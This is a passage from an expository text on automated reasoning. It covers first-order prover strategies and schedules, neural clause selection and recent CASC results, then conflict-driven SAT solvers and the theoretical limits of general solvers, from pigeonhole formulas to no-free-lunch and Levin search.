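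Another choice is literal selection. A literal is one of the statements in a clause, with its "not" if it has one, and the prover can insist on dealing with a particular literal first. A general rule for driving might be:

```
not truck-at(x, s), or not road(x, y), or truck-at(y, result(drive(x, y), s))
```

If the prover selects the road literal, it finds the four roads in the delivery task and produces four specific rules. If it selects the first literal instead, it can start with any situation for which it has the truck's location, and there is no limit to the number of these situations.

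The prover must also pick the next passive clause. Short clauses are attractive because they are closer to empty, but a prover that always picks the shortest may never reach a long clause that the proof needs. Picking the oldest clause avoids this but makes the search breadth-first and slow. Most provers alternate between the two in a fixed ratio, and the best ratio depends on the problems. Chvalovský and colleagues optimised strategies separately for problems from Coq and Isabelle, two proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs people write in them. The best strategy they found for Coq picked four old clauses for every short one, and the best for Isabelle picked sixteen.

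A good strategy does not have to be complete, because a guarantee of eventually finding a proof has little practical value if the prover has only 12 seconds. An automatic search on TPTP produced five complementary strategies, none of which used literal selection that preserves completeness. The best of the five solved 9,265 problems, compared with 8,574 for the default strategy.

### Many short runs

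In 1997, a prover called Gandalf won a division of the CADE ATP System Competition (CASC), the annual world championship for theorem provers, by running several strategies in turn. Since then, provers have commonly used schedules, which give each strategy a share of the available time.

An invented example shows why this works. A prover has three strategies and 60 seconds for each of ten problems. The table gives the seconds each strategy needs on each problem, with a dash where the strategy never finishes.

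| Strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| Old clauses first | – | 3 | – | – | – | – | 2 | 5 | – | – |
| No term ordering | 6 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 10 | – |

The default strategy solves six problems in the full 60 seconds. A schedule that runs it for 9 seconds, "old clauses first" for 5 and "no term ordering" for 10 solves eight problems in 24 seconds. It misses problem 6, which needs another 41 seconds of the default strategy when only 36 remain. The other two strategies solve only three and two problems respectively on their own, but they solve problems that the default does not.

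Real provers also solve most problems quickly and very few slowly, so the last minute of a long run usually adds little. Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda (2024), in *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction*, built schedules for Vampire from a much larger table of this kind. Their program repeatedly took an unsolved problem from TPTP, tried random strategies until one solved it, and adjusted that strategy to solve the problem faster. After 20 days on 120 processor cores, it had 1,096 strategies, which together solved 6,796 of 7,866 problems.

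A second program turned these results into a schedule. At each step, it added the slice, or extended the earlier slice, that would solve the most new problems per second. In the example above, it would first schedule one second of the default strategy to solve problems 1 and 2, then extend this by a second to solve problem 3. With about two minutes per problem, the default strategy solved 4,264 problems. The program calculated that a schedule built after two hours of searching for strategies would solve 5,403, and one built after the full 20 days would solve 6,449. These totals are slightly optimistic. When Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda ran a longer schedule that was calculated to solve 6,789 problems, it solved 6,612, mostly because some slices ended just too early.

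In *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026), Schulz explains that E classifies each problem by simple features, such as the number of clauses and whether it contains equality, then uses the schedule for that class. Schulz tested about 1,615 strategies and kept 420.

Some slices are very short. In a 2026 competition log on the TPTP website (TPTP, 2026), Vampire starts seven strategies at once on one problem. Four reach their limits in less than a twentieth of a second, and Vampire immediately starts others. Satisfiability solvers use similar portfolios.

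### Fitting the schedule to the library

A strategy contains no facts about trucks or algebra, and a schedule accepts any problem in first-order logic. But the schedule depends on which problems people have collected in TPTP, and it may do worse on other problems.

To measure this, Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda built schedules from 80% of the problems and tested them on the other 20%. They scaled both results to the whole library of 7,866 problems. With about 32 seconds per problem, a schedule solved the equivalent of 5,986 training problems but 5,616 unseen ones, a drop of 6%. The best remedy they found gave more weight to the number of problems a slice solved and less to its length, which favoured longer slices that solved several problems. The schedule then solved the equivalent of 5,905 training problems and 5,704 unseen ones.

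Finding the best possible schedule for the training problems helped less. For schedules limited to two minutes, an exact method took over 16 hours to find one, while the step-by-step method took under a minute. The exact method's schedule solved on average 45 more training problems than the step-by-step method's, but only 8.5 more unseen ones.

CASC has rules to limit this kind of tuning. Entrants may not store information about individual problems, and the organisers shuffle the formulas so that provers cannot benefit from a familiar layout. According to Geoff Sutcliffe, who runs the competition, the organisers also prefer problems from a new version of TPTP, which is released only after the event begins. New problems can fill up to half of each category, if there are enough of them.

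In the 2025 first-order division, 43 of the 500 problems were new. According to the results published by TPTP, Vampire solved 77% of the new problems and 92% of the older ones, while E solved 37% and 76%. The new problems may have been harder. Prover9, which the competition has kept unchanged since 2009 for comparison, also did worse on them, solving 19% of the new problems and 24% of the older ones. Its smaller drop could mean that Vampire and E were tuned to the older problems, but 43 problems are too few to separate the effects of tuning and difficulty.

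### Learning which clause to pick

A prover can select clauses using scores from a neural network instead of a fixed ratio of old to short clauses. In *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025), adding such a network to Vampire's baseline strategy increased the number of TPTP problems solved by 20%, counting only problems not used in training.

The network processes the problem once, as a graph, and then scores each new clause using the clause's structure and the clauses it was derived from. Training alternates between two steps. Vampire attempts the training problems and records which of the available clauses ended up in a proof, and the training program then adjusts the network to score those clauses better than the others.

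Chvalovský and colleagues trained separate networks for TPTP and for problems from three proof assistants. They tested on the training problems for TPTP, but on 5,000 unseen problems for each proof assistant.

| Problems | Default strategy | With a network trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| TPTP (15,500) | 8,511 | 10,864 |
| Mizar (5,000) | 1,543 | 3,101 |
| Isabelle (5,000) | 2,178 | 2,715 |
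| Coq (5,000) | 399 | 772 |

After full training on one collection, however, the networks made Vampire perform worse on the others than it did with its default strategy. The exception was the network trained on TPTP, which helped on Mizar problems, but TPTP includes 1,840 problems from Mizar. When Chvalovský and colleagues removed these and retrained the network, the advantage disappeared. They suspect that the networks mostly learn to cope with how each collection's problems are written in logic, but they have not confirmed this.

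A single network trained on all four collections solved between 95% and 101% as many problems as the specialised networks, and took 17 days to train. It works well on the kinds of problem in its training data, but someone has to collect those problems first, so this guidance is closer to domain-dependent knowledge than to a heuristic that a planner computes.

A trained network can make up for poor choices in the rest of a strategy. With one, the strategy without term ordering solved 61.3% of TPTP, up from 40.4% and more than the default strategy solved without a network. But networks add less to a good schedule, because its other strategies already solve many of the same problems. In a simulation on TPTP, adding strategies with networks to a schedule raised the total it could eventually solve by only 4.1%. The gain was larger with a limit of about 12 seconds, from 67.8% of problems to 76.1%.

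### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Nineteen systems entered CASC in 2025, according to Sutcliffe (2026) in *The CADE-30 Automated Theorem Proving System Competition*. Vampire became the first system to win all eight divisions, as CIIRC CTU's *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025) reports. The table shows how many problems Vampire and the runner-up solved with an acceptable proof in four divisions.

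| Division | Problems | Vampire 5.0 | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 500 | 455 | E, 364 |
| Higher-order logic | 500 | 439 | E, 374 |
| Equations only | 300 | 263 | Twee, 258 |
| Problems from Isabelle | 1,000 | 434 | E, 429 |

Vampire's lead was small in the last two divisions. Twee, which handles only equations, came within five problems of Vampire without adjusting its strategy to the input. E solved 36 Isabelle problems that no other system solved. The previous year's version of Vampire, which the organisers ran for comparison, solved 466 of the first-order problems, 11 more than the new version, although its solutions counted even without proofs.

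Twenty-three systems competed in July 2026, and Vampire won every division again, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). This version included neural networks trained on TPTP, which its developers tested on problems held out of training. Its schedule still ran many strategies without networks. Of the first seven strategies Vampire started in the competition log, three used a network.

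## SAT solvers that learn from conflicts

Satisfiability (SAT) solvers also use resolution, but on simpler clauses than those in a first-order prover. Each variable in a SAT problem stands for a statement that is either true or false, such as "the truck is at A after step 2". There are finitely many ways to assign the values, so a systematic search always ends, but it may take far too long. The 109 variables of the six-step delivery task allow 2^109, or about 6 × 10^32, assignments.

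Most leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). A CDCL solver guesses values until they contradict a clause, then works out which values caused the contradiction and adds a new clause that rules out that combination.

### Decisions and unit propagation

Four clauses are enough to show the method. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

```
1.  ¬a ∨ b
2.  ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d
3.  ¬b ∨ ¬d ∨ e
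4.  ¬d ∨ ¬e
```

Suppose these clauses are part of a larger problem, which also has a variable x that appears in none of them.

The solver begins by guessing the value of one variable, which is called a decision. It then looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false. The remaining literal has to be true, and setting it may force further values. This process is called unit propagation. When no more values are forced, the solver makes another decision. Each decision starts a new level, and the solver records the level of every forced value and the clause that forced it.

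| Level | Decision | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a is true | Clause 1 makes b true |
| 2 | x is true | Nothing in these four clauses |
| 3 | c is true | Clause 2 makes d true, then clause 3 makes e true |

Clause 4 needs d or e to be false, and both are true, so the solver has reached a conflict.

Older solvers that used DPLL, a backtracking method from the early 1960s, would undo the last decision and try c as false. They could then decide that d is true and reach the same contradiction between clauses 3 and 4. If they later changed x, they could repeat all of these steps.

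### Learning and jumping back

A CDCL solver analyses the conflict first:

1. It starts with the clause that is now false, ¬d ∨ ¬e.
2. Clause 3 forced e to be true, so the solver resolves clauses 3 and 4 on e. The result is ¬b ∨ ¬d.
3. Only one literal in this clause, ¬d, comes from level 3, so the solver stops and adds the clause to the problem.

The learned clause means that b and d cannot both be true. It doesn't contain a, c or x, so it applies whatever values they have.

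The solver then jumps back to the latest level at which any of the learned clause's other literals was assigned. The only other literal is ¬b, and b was assigned at level 1, so the solver undoes c and x. Undoing x loses no useful work, because x had no part in the conflict. At level 1, b is still true, so the learned clause makes d false, and clause 2 then makes c false. All four clauses are now satisfied, whatever the values of e and x.

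The analysis could have gone one step further by resolving ¬b ∨ ¬d with clause 2 to get ¬b ∨ ¬c. This clause is also correct, but after the jump it would make only c false and leave d unassigned. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) explains that the most effective solvers stop at the first clause with a single literal from the latest level, which also allows the longest jump back.

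If a conflict occurs when no decisions are in place, the problem has no solution. Learning cannot produce this result by mistake, because each learned clause follows from the original clauses by resolution and so never excludes a solution. Soar's learned rules, by contrast, could be too general.

### Watched literals

Moskewicz and colleagues at Princeton, Berkeley and MIT built the solver Chaff in 2001 to make each of these steps fast. They report in *Chaff* that on most problems solvers spend over 90% of their time on unit propagation. The obvious method is to count the false literals in every clause and update the count after each assignment. Most of these updates achieve nothing, because a clause with ten literals forces no assignment until nine of them are false.

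Chaff instead watches two literals in each clause, neither of them false. While both stay that way, the clause cannot force a value on any variable, so Chaff ignores it. If one becomes false, Chaff looks for another literal in the clause that isn't false and watches that instead. If there isn't one, the other watched literal has to be true.

In the delivery task, one clause can require that one of the ten actions happens at step 1. The truck and package both start at A, so unit propagation soon rules out every action except loading at A and driving to B. If Chaff is watching the literals for those two actions, it rules out the other eight without visiting this clause. If its next decision sets driving to false, it visits the clause and sets loading to true. When Chaff jumps back, it doesn't have to update the watched literals.

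### Choosing a variable

Chaff also introduced a way to choose the next decision that takes little computation, called VSIDS (Variable State Independent Decaying Sum). Every literal has a counter that starts at zero. When the solver adds a clause, it raises the counter of each literal in the clause by 1. For each decision, it picks the unassigned literal with the highest counter and makes it true. From time to time, it divides all the counters by a constant. With a constant of 2, a clause learned five divisions ago counts for only 1/2^5 = 1/32 as much as a new one, so the solver favors literals from recent conflicts.

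In the example, ¬b and ¬d each appear in two of the four clauses, and every other literal appears in at most one. If these were the only clauses, VSIDS would therefore have started by making b or d false and avoided the conflict. After the solver learns ¬b ∨ ¬d, the counters for ¬b and ¬d both rise to 3.

The counters change only at conflicts, so they take little time to maintain. Moskewicz and colleagues found that VSIDS made Chaff about ten times faster on the hardest problems and no slower on the easier ones.

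### Restarts and deletion

A solver can also restart, dropping all its decisions but keeping its learned clauses and counters. Chaff may restart thousands of times on one hard problem. Restarting lets it replace early decisions that now look poor, and is also a remedy for unusually long runs.

Learned clauses pile up quickly, and too many slow the solver, much as chunks that took long to match slowed Soar. *Too much information* (2022) shows that clause learning without deletion can often make the search far slower. Solvers therefore delete most learned clauses. Chaff drops a clause once more than 100 to 200 of its literals have become unassigned. Glucose, which won competitions in 2011 and 2012, ranks clauses by the number of different levels among their literals and tends to keep those with few. For ¬b ∨ ¬d this number is 2, because b belongs to level 1 and d to level 3.

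### From GRASP to Kissat

Clause learning of this kind began with GRASP, a solver from 1996. In *GRASP*, Marques-Silva and Sakallah describe it as "premised on the inevitability of conflicts during the search". MiniSat came after Chaff, and Eén and Sörensson presented it in *An Extensible SAT-solver* with enough detail for readers to write their own solver. Many later solvers started from MiniSat's code.

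The next large improvement was to simplify the clauses before the search. The most effective technique is variable elimination, which replaces the clauses that contain a variable with the results of resolving them on it, provided this doesn't increase the number of clauses. In the example, eliminating e replaces clauses 3 and 4 with ¬b ∨ ¬d, so before making any decision the solver already has the clause it would have learned from the conflict. From 2009, winning solvers also simplified during the search. From 2016, they alternated between two modes, one with few restarts for problems that have a solution and one with many restarts for problems that don't.

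CaDiCaL and Kissat, both from Armin Biere's group, combine these techniques with local search, which changes one variable's value at a time to satisfy more clauses. Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues write in *CaDiCaL 3.0* that Kissat gains speed by omitting features that many applications need.

For *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues collected the old programs, repaired them and ran them on the same computers with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved on three sets, from the extended results in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024).

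| Solver | 2022 competition (400) | 2023 competition (400) | Anniversary collection (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992), no clause learning | 14 | 51 | 831 |
| GRASP (1997) | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| MiniSat (2006) | 147 | 125 | 2,700 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 266 | 256 | 3,784 |
| Kissat (2020) | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |

GRASP did slightly worse than Boehm1 on all three sets, so clause learning alone was not enough. GRASP ran a slow calculation at every decision to choose a variable, and the large gains came once Chaff had made the whole search loop fast.

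Both of GRASP's inventors have argued that SAT solving saw no major breakthrough in the following two decades, but the table makes this hard to defend if a breakthrough means solving many more problems. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they have a stake in the result because they have entered and organised competitions, and that developers test new ideas on problems from earlier competitions. But the newer solvers also did better on problems from 2002 and 2011. Outside the competition, the evidence is more mixed. In one comparison cited in *The SAT Museum*, which used optimisation problems solved by calling a SAT solver repeatedly, competition winners from 2016 to 2020 improved on MiniSat in only two families of problems.

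Kissat or a solver built on it has won the main track every year since 2020 except 2023, when a version of CaDiCaL called SBVA-CaDiCaL won. A new version of Kissat won all three of the track's categories in 2024. The 2025 winner, a variant of Kissat that language models helped to rewrite, solved 327 of 400 problems, while Kissat itself solved 321. The 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetry, and solved 276 problems from a new set, according to SAtRes's *Our FLoC 2026* (2026).

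### Answers that a small program can check

A CDCL solver is goal-agnostic in the sense that the user can change the goal without changing the solver's code. Its input contains only numbered variables and clauses. "The truck is at A after step 2" might be variable 17, and nothing in the file connects it with trucks. To change the destination in the delivery task, the user changes a clause about the final step. The solver computes its VSIDS counters from the clauses and from conflicts during the run, so they are as domain-independent as FF's heuristics.

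The user doesn't have to trust the solver when it reports a solution either, because a short program can check the solution by substituting its values into every clause. This check is worth making because the original versions of GRASP and a successor to Chaff both reported a solution to a problem that had none. Biere and colleagues traced errors like this to old code that mishandled large inputs or modern 64-bit computers.

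If the solver reports that there is no solution, it can supply its learned clauses, in order, as a proof. To check ¬b ∨ ¬d, a checker assumes the opposite, that b and d are both true. Clause 3 then makes e true and clause 4 makes it false, so the learned clause must hold. The checker uses only unit propagation, makes no decisions, and needs no record of how the solver found the clause. It checks each clause in the list this way until it reaches the empty clause.

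The SAT Competition has required such proofs since 2013. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* that entrants chose one of three checking systems, each ending in a formally verified checker. The solver had 5,000 seconds and the checker had 45,000, and a problem counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time.

Checking a proof takes about as long as solving the problem, and often longer if the proof is in DRAT, a common format. *Efficient Proof Checking with LRAT in CADICAL* (Pollitt, Fleury and Biere, 2023) presents a version of CaDiCaL that writes proofs in LRAT, a format that lists the earlier clauses the checker needs at each step. These proofs are harder to produce but much faster to check. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) report that CaDiCaL is slower than Kissat at solving, but much faster when the time to produce and check the proof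 is included.

A solver's proof applies only to the clauses it is given. If whoever encoded the delivery task forgot the action of loading at A, the solver could correctly prove that the clauses allow no six-step plan, even if the actual task has one.

### What people tuned

The solver computes its scores during the run, but its designers chose how to compute them, how fast they decay, when to restart, which clauses to delete and how much to simplify. These choices encode no facts about any domain, but they suit some problems better than others.

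Moskewicz and colleagues, who built the solver Chaff, tried the existing ways of choosing variables and designed a new one, VSIDS, to do better on "the range of problems on which we tested our solver". Many of these problems came from checking microprocessor designs. In one set of 100, Chaff solved every problem within 100 seconds, while the older solver SATO failed on 32 of the first 41.

A setting that helps on most problems can hurt on others. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) tuned Kissat for a family of combinatorial problems called Zamkeller. Most of the large gain came from switching off two simplification settings, one of them variable elimination.

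Rankings also depend on which problems are used. Kissat solved 10 more problems than CaDiCaL on the 2022 set but 36 fewer on the 2023 set. Entrants must supply some of the competition's problems, and Biere and colleagues note that in 2023 several teams arguably submitted problems that favoured their own techniques.

### Pigeons and parity

Some problems defeat CDCL however well people tune it. Suppose eleven packages have to go into ten vans, and each van holds one package. A person can see at once that this is impossible. For n vans and n + 1 packages, the clauses are:

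```
package i is in van 1, or in van 2, ..., or in van n      for each package i
package i is not in van j, or package k is not in van j   for each van j and each

pair of packages i, k
```

With ten vans, the formula has only 110 variables and 561 clauses. Logicians call it the pigeonhole formula, with pigeons in place of packages and holes in place of vans. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of its shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of vans.

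A CDCL solver that reports "no solution" has produced a resolution proof, whether or not it prints one. Each conflict adds at most one resolution step per variable to that proof. If the shortest resolution proof has L steps and the problem has v variables, the solver needs at least roughly L/v conflicts, however good its decisions and restarts are.

Haken considered assignments that almost work, in which every package but one has a van to itself. In any resolution proof, each of these assignments must falsify some long clause, meaning one that mentions many pairings of package and van. Each long clause is false under only a tiny fraction of these assignments, so the proof needs an enormous number of long clauses. A counting argument would take one line, but resolution cannot express the fact that eleven is more than ten.

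Parity constraints cause similar trouble. Suppose x + y, y + z and x + z must all be odd. Adding the three sums gives 2x + 2y + 2z, which is even, but three odd numbers add up to an odd number, so the constraints can't all hold. CDCL handles a case this small easily, but it can need exponentially long proofs for large, densely connected systems, as Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*. Gauss-Jordan elimination, the school method of adding equations to remove unknowns, solves such systems in polynomial time, but it works only on linear equations.

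Haken's result applies to resolution on the original variables. Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that pigeonhole formulas have short proofs if steps may also define new variables. The 2023 competition winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, adds variables when this reduces the number of clauses. Solvers can also use symmetry. The vans are interchangeable, so a solver can assume that the first package is in van 1 and skip nine equivalent cases. DRAT proofs can include both kinds of step, so a checker can still verify the answer. But people had to identify each kind of structure and add a technique for it, and these techniques do not help with every formula that is hard for resolution.

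### Why large industrial formulas are often easy

SAT is NP-complete, and random formulas with only a few hundred variables can be very hard to solve. Yet solvers often handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, and researchers have proposed several explanations for this.

One is community structure. If we draw a line between every two variables that share a clause, the variables of an industrial formula tend to form groups, with many lines within each group and few between groups. In the delivery task, the variables for one moment share clauses with each other and with those for the next moment, but not with those for a much later moment. A solver might be able to work on one group at a time.

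Newsham and colleagues found in 2014 that measures of community structure predicted solvers' running times on industrial formulas better than the number of variables or clauses did. But this correlation doesn't show that community structure makes a formula easy. A hundred large pigeonhole formulas with no variables in common have almost perfect community structure, yet CDCL cannot refute even one of them quickly. Mull, Fremont and Seshia proved a stronger result in 2016. They showed that a standard method for generating random formulas that resemble industrial ones can produce highly modular formulas that still require exponentially long resolution proofs.

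Another explanation is that industrial formulas without a solution have short proofs. For instance, the proof that a circuit design lacks a particular mistake may involve only a small part of the circuit. This explanation must be partly right, because a solver that takes an hour to show that a formula has no solution has found a proof short enough to write in an hour. But it explains little for the same reason. It leaves open why these formulas have short proofs and how the solver finds them, and it doesn't cover formulas that have a solution.

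*Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) shows that restarts at the right moments can make clause learning very powerful, but a real solver has to guess when those moments are. *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (2014) analyses a solver that makes enough of its decisions at random. If a proof exists in which no clause has more than k literals, this solver will probably finish within about n^(2k+2) conflicts, where n is the number of variables. This bound is far too weak to explain how well solvers perform in practice, since it allows 10^24 conflicts with 1,000 variables and k = 3. Atserias and Müller proved in 2019 that no method can find short proofs efficiently in every case unless P = NP.

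A related idea is that industrial formulas have small backdoors, sets of variables whose values, once set, make the rest of the problem easy. No one can yet use these explanations to predict reliably whether a CDCL solver will finish on a new industrial formula, so in practice people run the solver to find out.

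## What no general solver can do

Haken's result limits SAT solvers that rely on resolution. Other theorems apply to every solver for a given language, or to every method of a certain type, however well designed. Each has conditions that matter a great deal in practice.

### The complexity of planning

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. Part of the proof shows that a program can decide this with a small amount of memory. With n facts there are at most 2^n states, and a plan never needs to visit a state twice, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2^n steps. To check whether one state can reach another, the program tries every possible halfway state and checks the two halves separately, splitting each half again until only single steps are left. It never stores more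 than about n states at once.

This saves memory but not time. The delivery task has seven facts, so the program splits the plan seven times, with 128 halfway states to try at each level. Checking a single goal state could take up to (2 × 128)^7 calls, or about 7 × 10^16, although only 12 states can occur.

The other half of the proof shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander translated Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into planning problems. The facts record the symbol in each memory cell and the machine's current position and state. The actions carry out the machine's instructions, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. No action needs more than two preconditions and two effects, so planning remains this hard even when every action is that simple.

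In the Tower of Hanoi, even writing down the plan takes exponential time. The player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they all have to move again. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then:

```
M(1) = 1
M(n) = M(n − 1) + 1 + M(n − 1)
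     = 2^n − 1
```

The Tower of Hanoi with 64 disks can be described in PDDL with one action and 67 objects, but a planner that printed a billion moves per second would need about 585 years to print the plan. The puzzle is easy apart from the length of the answer. A plan always exists, and a few lines of code can work out the next move without any search.

Richer languages can make planning undecidable. David Chapman proved this in the 1980s for a language in which actions could create new objects. Bylander cites later work by Erol and colleagues showing that planning in this kind of language is undecidable only if the number of objects is infinite. Unlimited numbers, which PDDL has allowed since 2002, have the same effect. Two counters that actions can raise, lower and compare with zero can imitate any computer program. A planner that always answered correctly could therefore tell whether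 any program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. HTN planning is also undecidable in its general form, because methods can call each other without limit.

PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case over all domains, but a particular domain can be much easier. In the blocks domain, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, though finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. Bylander looked for restrictions on actions that would make every problem easy, and found only severe ones. One was that actions have no preconditions, and he thought this was the only easy case that means-ends analysis could readily solve. He called the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning".

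HSP and FF appeared within six years of Bylander's results. Both used the delete relaxation to guide their search, which is another easy case on Bylander's list if no action requires a fact to be false.

### P versus NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Bylander's theorem rules out a planner that is fast on every problem only if P and PSPACE are different, which was unproved when he wrote. A proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that P and PSPACE are different, because PSPACE contains NP.

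P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*. He believes P ≠ NP but does not expect a person or a machine to prove it in his lifetime.

AI systems settled two related questions in the autumn of 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three literals per clause, needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for n variables and some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. A Claude model found the algorithm, and the proof is formalised in Lean. Such a running time can still grow faster than any fixed power of n, so P versus NP remains open.

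OpenAI had announced a similar algorithm a day earlier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm would do better than exhaustive search only on inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The other question was whether VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved this inequality in November. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the new proofs raised it to 96%.

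Resolving P versus NP would not settle how useful solvers are. As Fortnow points out, P could equal NP but the algorithm that proves it could be too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while SAT solvers continued to work well on the problems people care about.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s, some researchers promoted evolutionary algorithms as robust methods for a wide range of problems. David Wolpert and William Macready replied in 1995 with the no-free-lunch theorem. It covers algorithms that search a finite set of points by evaluating one new point at a time. An algorithm receives only the value of each point it evaluates, and can use the values so far to choose the next point.

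Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, give a later and sharper version. Let F be a set of functions that assign values to the points. F is closed under permutation if shuffling the values of any function in F among the points always gives another function in F. The set of all possible functions has this property. The theorem states that the following equation holds for every pair of algorithms a and b, every number of looks m, every way of scoring the values seen and every score k, if and only if F is closed under permutation:

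```
number of functions in F on which a scores k after m looks
  = number of functions in F on which b scores k after m looks
```

The smallest interesting case has two points, left and right, and two values, 0 and 1. There are only two algorithms, because after the first point is read, only one remains. The table lists the values each algorithm reads, in order.

| Left value | Right value | Starting on the left | Starting on the right |
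|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The last two columns each contain the same four sequences once, so any way of scoring the sequences gives both algorithms the same overall result. If 1 marks a goal, for example, each algorithm finds a goal on its first look in two cases, on its second look in one case, and never in the remaining case.

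Now suppose that the third function cannot occur. The algorithm that starts on the right finds a goal at the first look whenever there is one, while the other sometimes needs two looks. The theorem no longer applies, because shuffling the values 0, 1 gives 1, 0, which is not in the set.

The standard reply to the theorem is that real problems are like this smaller set. In the delivery task, the distance to the goal ranges from 0 to 8, but one action can change it by at most 1, because the truck can undo any action with another. Shuffling the distances among the states could put a 0 next to an 8. Igel and Toussaint prove that the theorem's condition never holds when the difference between neighbouring points is limited in this way.

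Planning problems are also unusual because they have short descriptions. Twenty true-or-false facts give about a million states, and there are 2^1,048,576 ways to mark each state as a goal or not. A 2,000-character description has about 16,000 bits, so descriptions of that length can express at most 2^16,000 of those ways. A planner also reads the description, whereas the theorem's algorithms use only the values of the points they have visited.

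This reply removes an obstacle but does not identify a good algorithm. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) explains that restricting the class of problems introduces structure that some algorithms can exploit. A planner that relies on the delete relaxation still does badly in the Spanner domain, where the structure is different.

### Nearly perfect heuristics

Better heuristics cannot always rescue A* either. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, studied an imaginary heuristic that is too low by at most a small constant c. If h*(s) is the true remaining cost from state s, the estimate is:

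```
h(s) = max(h*(s) − c, 0)
```

To prove that a plan is optimal, A* has to expand every state whose g + h is below the plan's cost. If the estimate h is just 1 too low, this includes every state on every optimal plan except the goal.

In the ten-package delivery task, the truck can load the packages in any order, so each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of loaded packages occurs in some optimal plan. Unloading at C gives another 1,024 states, and the truck passes through B once full and once empty, which adds two more. A* has to expand all 2,050 states to find a plan with 24 steps. With n packages the total is 2 × 2^n + 2, which is more than 2 × 10^15 for fifty packages.

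Helmert and Röger proved similar results for several standard domains. In Gripper, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, there are 10,092,544 reachable states. If the heuristic has an error of 1, A* must expand 5,046,269 of them. With an error of 3, it must expand all but 34. An older theorem by Ira Pohl had suggested that a constant error was harmless, but it assumed a single goal state and a single route to each state. In planning, different orders of the same steps usually lead to the same state.

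Real heuristics are unlikely to be this accurate. For any of the early competition domains in which finding an optimal plan is NP-hard, a polynomial-time method for computing such an estimate would prove that P = NP.

The result does not apply to planners that accept any valid plan. FF solved all 20 standard Gripper problems in a few milliseconds, while two leading optimal planners could solve no more than eight. FF can pick one order for the balls and stop when it finds a plan, but an optimal planner has to rule out every shorter plan.

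An optimal planner can also avoid the problem by using symmetry reduction alongside its heuristic. If it detects that the ten packages are interchangeable, it only has to record how many are in the truck, which reduces the 2,050 states to 11 + 11 + 2 = 24. Helmert and Röger recommended this kind of reduction over further work on heuristic estimates.

### Universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a solver that is nearly as fast as the best possible program for a problem, in a particular mathematical sense. It works on any problem for which a computer can check a proposed solution:

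1. List every possible program as a string of bits, using a code in which no program is the beginning of another.
2. Run all the programs in parallel, giving a program of l bits a fraction 2^−l of the time. Each extra bit halves a program's share.
3. Check everything that the programs output, and stop at the first correct solution.

Suppose some program p, with l(p) bits, solves the problem. It receives a fraction 2^−l(p) of the time, so Levin's search finishes within:

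```
2^l(p) × (running time of p + time to check its answer)
```

The first factor depends on the length of p but not on the size of the instance. For a 100-bit program it is 2^100, or about 10^30, so if the program takes one second, Levin's search could take 4 × 10^22 years. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and few useful programs are that short.

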